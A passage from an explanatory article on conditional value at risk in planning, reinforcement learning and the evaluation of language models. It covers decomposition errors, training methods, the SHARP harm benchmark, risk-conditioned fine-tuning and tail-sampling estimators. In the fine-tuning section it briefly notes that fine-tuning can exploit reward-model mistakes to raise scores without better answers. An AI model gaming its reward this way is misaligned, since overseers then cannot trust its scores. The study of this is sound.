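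The result contradicts the optimality claims of several published planners, including the one Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes proposed for their automated taxi. It doesn't affect the formula for a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues also show that a similar method works for VaR.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to policies whose actions depend on the current tail level. In the counterexample, the planner's policy takes the sure action at tail levels below 0.6 and the risky one above. The opponent would have to raise the tail level in the first state to 1 to do the most damage to the sure action, but the policy would then switch to the risky action. The calculation therefore leaves out the reweighting that gives the true CVaR. Godbout and Durand prove that the calculated value is never below the true one, so any error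 makes the policy look safer than it is.

They also prove that a better algorithm can't always solve this, because in some problems no single policy of this kind is best for every starting α. In a small problem with three actions, the best policies for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with a tail level of 0.5, but each requires a different action there. They recommend searching for the best policy for one starting α at a time.

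An older approach avoids the error by tracking the reward earned so far. Under the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, maximising CVaR for a fixed cutoff b means minimising the average shortfall below b. A planner can do this by working backwards. In the coin-toss example, the right cutoff is 4. In the bad state, the certain −1 falls short of the cutoff by 5, while the gamble falls short by 4 on average, so the policy gambles as planned.

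The planner then has to consider every possible running total. In the usual version, the only reward comes at the end of the run. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) spreads that reward over the steps without changing the objective, and proves that the calculation converges. Its experiments cover only problems small enough for the planner to store every value in a table.

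### Why training for CVaR is wasteful

Most developers of large policies use the standard training method instead of planning backwards. This method trains only on the worst α-fraction of each batch of runs, so with 400 runs and α = 5%, it uses 20 runs and discards 380.

In the guarded maze described earlier, Greenberg and colleagues found that up to half of the runs in a batch took the safe long route, but those runs were never among the worst 5%. In a driving game with α = 1%, the standard CVaR training method ended with a worse CVaR than a method that maximised the average return. Training a policy for CVaR therefore doesn't show that its CVaR is good.

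Greenberg and colleagues combined their two remedies, gradually narrowing training to the worst runs and sampling dangerous conditions more often, and reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% in the driving game. Neither remedy worked alone in the maze. With only the narrowing, training led to the short, guarded route, and with only the extra sampling, training still left out the successful runs. The extra sampling requires control over the training conditions.

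*Return Capping* doesn't need that control. It caps high returns instead of discarding the runs that earned them, so the policy can learn from a run that reached the goal without being rewarded for unusual luck. The correct cap is the VaR of the best policy, which is unknown in advance, so the method estimates it from recent runs and keeps the cap at or above a chosen minimum.

In a continuous version of the maze, return capping found the route with the best CVaR in all six training runs, compared with two of six for a stronger version of the standard method and none for the standard method itself. In a grid version, return capping needed about half as many steps as the stronger method. Results in both mazes were sensitive to the minimum cap. Setting it to the theoretically correct value gave poor results, probably because the policy settled on the short route before finding the long one.

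*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* takes its second learning signal from the quantiles between 0 and α, which the method can learn step by step from every run. The experiments used 20 runs per update, so at α = 10% the standard method learned from only two of them. Over ten random seeds, the new method quickly settled on the safe route in a maze, while return capping didn't find it every time. In a simulated moon landing at α = 20%, only the new method came close to always avoiding the side with unpredictable rewards.

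The maze comparison may be unfair to return capping because it appears to have used the theoretically correct cap, which had worked badly in return capping's own maze tests. The quantile method also lacks a proof that its added signal leads to the best policy from any starting point. Its inventors suggest reducing that signal's weight to zero during training, so that training ends with the standard method alone.

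## How is CVaR applied to language models?

When the policy is a language model, the prompt is the situation, writing an answer is a run, and the answer's score is the return. The score usually comes from another model, which may be a reward model trained on human preferences or a judge, a language model that grades answers according to written instructions.

### Prompts, repeated answers and workflows

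A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can get a good answer one time and a harmful one the next. An evaluator can therefore take the tail over prompts or over repeated answers to one prompt. Suppose model A always fails on 100 of 1,000 prompts and never on the others, while model B fails on 10% of its answers to every prompt. A failure scores 0 and a success 1. The table gives the CVaR at α = 0.10.

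| How the evaluator takes the tail | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Over prompts, each scored by its average answer | 0 | 0.9 |
| Over answers to each prompt, then averaged across prompts | 0.9 | 0 |
| Over prompts, with one answer each | 0 | close to 0 |

A test with one answer per prompt detects both kinds of failure but can't distinguish them. The difference matters because model A's developer has to find the prompts that cause the failures, whereas model B's developer could generate several answers and filter out the bad ones.

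Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025) design a filter of this kind in *Unsupervised Conformal Inference* and use CVaR to define one test of it. The filter drops the answers that agree least with the others. It passes the test if the worst factual errors among the dropped answers exceed those among the kept ones by a specified amount. The researchers use earlier batches of answers to set the filter's strictness, and prove that a new batch will then pass with a chosen probability. Their proof assumes that a stricter filter never turns a pass into a fail. This isn't always true of the CVaR test, because once the filter has dropped the only bad answer, dropping good ones too can shrink the difference in errors.

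In a workflow that chains several model calls, a run is the whole chain and its return is the total reward, so the tail consists of whole chains rather than single calls.

### Social harm across 901 prompts

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) measures the tail across prompts. The study collected one answer from each of 11 language models to each of 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three judge models graded each answer on bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability (whether its claims are sound), without being told which model wrote it.

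After the judges' grades are combined, each answer has four harm grades h between 0 and 1. Written as a return, its score is

ln(1 − h_bias) + ln(1 − h_fairness) + ln(1 − h_ethics) + ln(1 − h_epistemic)

SHARP reports the negative of this sum as a risk. A harmless answer scores 0. An answer graded 0.5 on all four dimensions scores −2.77, which is worse than the −2.30 for an answer graded 0.9 on one dimension and 0 on the rest. Abhishek and colleagues stress that these scores are only for comparing models and do not measure real-world harm.

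At α = 0.05, CVaR averages each model's 45 or so lowest scores. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.05 | 95% interval for CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.16 | −1.69 | −2.00 to −1.31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.46 | −3.50 | −3.83 to −3.15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.45 | −3.78 | −4.25 to −3.30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −1.21 | −5.29 | −5.61 to −4.95 |
| DeepSeek Chat | −1.30 | −5.73 | −6.49 to −5.11 |
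| Llama 3.1 405B | −2.15 | −8.40 | −10.17 to −6.89 |

The paper's tables do not support its abstract's claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the closest means of any pair, and their CVaRs differ by about 8%, with overlapping intervals. gpt-oss-120b ranks seventh and DeepSeek Chat eighth on both mean risk and CVaR, and the 95% interval for the difference between their CVaRs includes zero, yet the paper presents this pair as a case where the tail changes the decision.

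In this experiment, ranking the 11 models by CVaR instead of the mean only swapped second and third place. The two rankings might differ more on other prompts.

The breakdown of the tail score by type of harm is more informative. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, epistemic unreliability accounts for 33% of the score and bias for 26%. For Llama 3.3 70B, bias accounts for 44% and epistemic unreliability for 19%, so the developers of the two models would have different problems to work on first.

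A model can also score well by refusing to answer, because SHARP doesn't measure whether an answer is useful. With only one answer per prompt, nobody can tell whether a prompt in the tail always gets a bad answer or got one by chance.

### Training one model for several tail levels

Fine-tuning with a reward model usually maximises the average score of a model's answers, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Risk-averse RLHF maximises CVaR instead, but it requires a separate model for each α. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) later trained a single model that takes α as an input, so an operator can choose how cautious it should be without retraining it.

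They take the tail over repeated answers to each prompt and then average across prompts. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The method draws a batch of prompts and a tail level for each one.
2. The model writes several answers to each prompt at that tail level.
3. A small network predicts the cutoff for each prompt and tail level, and the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula uses it to turn the answers' scores into an estimate of CVaR.
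4. The method adjusts both the model and the cutoff network to raise that estimate.

Liu and colleagues make the model respond to the chosen level α by adding about 1% more parameters, whose effect depends on α. Writing α into the prompt worked less well.

In the three benchmarks, a model has to complete film reviews positively, continue a text without toxic language, and avoid harmful answers in 19 categories. The main tests used Pythia-70M, a very small model with 70 million parameters, and further tests used models with 2.8 and 8 billion. The researchers trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested the levels in between. The table gives the CVaR of Pythia-70M at the lowest and highest of those levels. Higher values are better in every column.

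| Version of the model | Avoiding harm, α = 0.2 | Avoiding harm, α = 0.8 | Film reviews, α = 0.2 | Film reviews, α = 0.8 | Avoiding toxicity, α = 0.2 | Avoiding toxicity, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 | −0.460 | −0.400 |
| Trained only for α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 | −0.292 | −0.094 |
| Trained only for α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 | −0.105 | −0.086 |
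| Trained separately for each tested α | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 | −0.104 | −0.079 |
| One model for all levels | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 | −0.105 | −0.083 |

The single model comes close to the separately trained ones in every column. The results also show that training for something near the average can neglect the tail. The model trained only for α = 0.9 wrote good film reviews overall, but the worst fifth of them scored lower than the worst fifth before fine-tuning.

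Whether safety requires an adjustable α is less clear. On harm and toxicity, the model trained only for α = 0.1 did almost as well as the adjustable one at every tested level. Training for such a low α noticeably lowered its score only on film reviews, where it scored 0.79 at α = 0.8, compared with 0.90 for the adjustable model. That gap is uncertain because the film-review scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2 across five training runs. The smallest α in training was 0.1, so the experiment also provides little evidence about failures that occur once in a thousand answers.

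The reward models that guided training also produced the scores in the table. Liu and colleagues warn that such models are imperfect substitutes for human judgment, and fine-tuning can exploit their mistakes to raise the score without improving the answers. As a partial check, they had a different language model compare the answers. It chose the separately trained models' answers over the single model's in 49% to 56% of comparisons, which supports the finding that the two approaches are about equally good. The researchers suggest that people also grade several answers to each prompt, so that an evaluator can average the worst grades.

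Liu and colleagues leave open how an operator should choose α. They note that no field seems to have a generally accepted procedure, and that analysts usually follow a regulation or compare several values. Their method also lets someone make a model less cautious by choosing a large α. For medical and legal uses, they recommend limiting users to a tested range and recording the level each user chooses.

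### Tail-Influence Sampling

Testing a workflow from start to finish is inefficient, because each run takes several model calls and most runs provide little information about the tail. Tail-Influence Sampling, a method from Bourigault and colleagues, instead tests the steps of a workflow separately and concentrates on the steps that most affect CVaR.

In one workflow, a model chooses among eight candidate solutions to a question about a company's financial report (from the FinQA dataset), then reviews its choice several times. Each review prompt contains the question, the latest solution, the model's stated confidence and an instruction, but no record of earlier reviews. Eight solutions and nine confidence levels give 72 possible review prompts, and the opening prompt brings the total to 73. The evaluator can write any of these prompts directly and get a response without running the earlier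 steps. Each response also provides information about every step where the same prompt might occur.

The method has four stages:

1. A pilot sends each prompt to the model the same number of times. From the responses, the evaluator estimates how the workflow moves from one prompt to the next, then calculates the return distribution and its VaR by working backwards.
2. For each pilot response, the evaluator calculates its influence, which is the effect it would have on the CVaR estimate, added up over all the steps at which the prompt can occur. The standard deviation of these effects is the prompt's influence score.
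3. The evaluator divides most of the remaining queries in proportion to the influence scores and spreads a small share evenly over all the prompts.
4. The final CVaR estimate uses only the new responses.

A one-step example shows what the influence score measures. Suppose a system sends each question to a calculation prompt or a summary prompt with equal chance. The calculation prompt returns 0 on 10% of questions and 1 on the rest. The summary prompt returns 0.6 or 1 equally often. At α = 0.10, the VaR is 0.6, and the CVaR is 0.3. By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, a response affects the CVaR only through its shortfall below 0.6. The summary prompt never has a shortfall, so its influence score is 0, even though its returns vary. For the calculation prompt, the score is

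0.5 × 0.6 × √(0.1 × 0.9) / 0.10 = 0.9

where 0.5 is the chance of using the prompt, 0.6 is the shortfall when it fails, and the square root is the standard deviation of a failure that occurs 10% of the time.

The expected squared error of the CVaR estimate is approximately the sum of σ²/n over all prompts, where σ is a prompt's influence score and n is the number of queries it gets. Splitting 1,000 queries equally between the two prompts gives a standard error of 0.9/√500, or about 0.040. Giving 900 of them to the calculation prompt lowers the standard error to 0.030.

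The method is weak when the pilot misses a rare bad response, because the prompt that can produce it then gets a low influence score and few further queries. On multiple-choice questions with six-call workflows, this made the estimates for two of six language models less accurate than those from an equal division of queries. Bourigault and colleagues therefore also tested an "anchored" version, which averages the influence-based shares with shares based on how often the workflow uses each prompt. In the same test, its squared error was less than a tenth of that from equal division for all six models. They prove that, when the number of queries is large, its squared error is at most about twice the lowest achievable.

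They first tested the basic method on CliffWalking, a simulated task in which an agent crosses a slippery grid beside a cliff. With the same number of simulated steps, the method's squared error was 76% lower than that of complete runs, so its typical error was about half as large.

According to the abstract, complete runs had 2.4 to 3.4 times the squared error of the anchored version on FinQA workflows with six calls. In the detailed results, the ratio ranges more widely, from about 1.6 to 3.4, across two styles of review and several budgets. These figures are for one small model, Phi-4-mini. Complete runs gave more accurate estimates in three-call reviews with another model, Qwen3-4B, whose failure rate was often below α.

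Tail-Influence Sampling works only if the evaluator can start any step from a chosen state and list all the states in advance. The review prompts meet this condition because they leave out the history. An assistant that keeps a whole conversation in its prompt has too many possible states to list, and one that changes a live database may be impossible to reset. The experiments also used responses drawn from fixed distributions instead of live calls, so they show savings in the number of queries but not in money or time.

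### The probability of a harmful answer

For very rare harms, an evaluator may want to know only how often they happen. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model's answer to a given prompt is harmful, using a judge that labels answers as harmful or not.

Ordinary sampling would need very many answers to find rare harms, so researchers have used importance sampling. They collect answers from an altered version of the model that produces harmful ones more often, then reweight those answers to represent the original model, just as an evaluator reweights a baseline policy's logs to represent a new policy.

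The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling for similar estimates, and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It requires access to the model's internal parameters, so outside evaluators can't use it on a model they can only query. The tests covered single answers from models that do not write out their reasoning first.

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a low probability for one wording is weak evidence that another is safe. Angell and colleagues therefore also forecast the worst case over many prompts. If a share F of prompts have a probability of harm at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. With F = 0.999 and 1,000 new prompts, that chance is about 63%.

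The forecasts were accurate when F was estimated from 30% of 7,725 reworded prompts and tested on the rest. But the prompts were split at random, so many of the test prompts were probably rewordings of questions already used to estimate F. Prompts on new subjects would be a harder test.

The probability of harm measures how often answers are harmful, whereas CVaR also depends on how harmful they are. If the judge only labels answers as harmful or harmless, and harmful answers are rarer than α, CVaR can be calculated from that probability and adds no information.

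The probability of a harmful answer is often easier to act on than CVaR. With a million queries a day, a probability of 1 in 10,000 means about 100 harmful answers a day. If harmful answers score 0 and others score 1, the same probability gives a CVaR of 0.998 at α = 0.05, which sounds reassuring. An evaluator could also use the importance weights to estimate CVaR by having the judge grade severity, but the altered model would then have to produce the most severe answers often enough to measure them.

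### Errors by the judge

An automated judge sometimes marks a good answer as a failure. If it does so more often than the model really fails, most of the failures in the tail are the judge's mistakes. The table shows the CVaR at α = 0.05 for a judge that misses 10% of real failures, with failures scored 0 and other answers 1.

| | Real failures | Good answers marked as failures | True CVaR | Measured CVaR |
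|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Model that fails twice as often | 0.2% | 1% | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Equally safe model with an unusual style | 0.1% | 2% | 0.98 | 0.58 |

For the original model, about 92% of the recorded failures are mistakes by the judge. Doubling the real failure rate lowers the measured CVaR by only 0.02, but a writing style that leads the judge to make more mistakes lowers it by 0.20. A developer who chose between these two changed models by measured CVaR would wrongly choose the one with the doubled failure rate.

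Graded scores have the same problem, because the lowest scores tend to be those the judge set too low. Suppose every answer deserves 0.8 and the judge's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The average score is still 0.8, but the judge's errors alone lower the CVaR at α = 0.05 to about 0.59.

Using several judges helps if their errors are independent and the evaluator averages their grades. SHARP instead combines the grades with a formula that gives extra weight to the most severe one. If one judge grades an answer's bias as 1 and the other two grade it as 0, the combined grade is 0.78, compared with an average of 0.33. That grade alone gives the answer a score of about −1.5, close to the average in Claude Sonnet 4.5's tail, so one mistaken judge can put an answer among that model's worst.

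Abhishek and colleagues checked how much the ranking of models depends on each judge. Leaving out GPT-5.1 changed nothing, and leaving out either of the other two reversed the order of three of the 55 pairs of models. The ranking is therefore fairly robust to one judge's errors, but this check can't detect errors that all three share. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested.

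Importance sampling doesn't remove the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 harmless answers as harmful, a model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 will appear to give harmful answers about 11 times in 10,000, however many samples the evaluator takes.

People can recheck the answers in the tail, which in SHARP would mean about 45 per model. This finds good answers that the judge scored low, but not harmful ones that it scored highly, because those lie outside the tail. People also have to grade a random sample of the high-scoring answers to look for those. Some tasks don't need a judge. Bourigault and colleagues scored their multiple-choice and financial answers with a formula, because the correct answers were known. For open-ended answers, an evaluator can publish the judge's error rates on human-graded examples next to the CVaR, so that readers can compare them with the test's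 reported failure rate.
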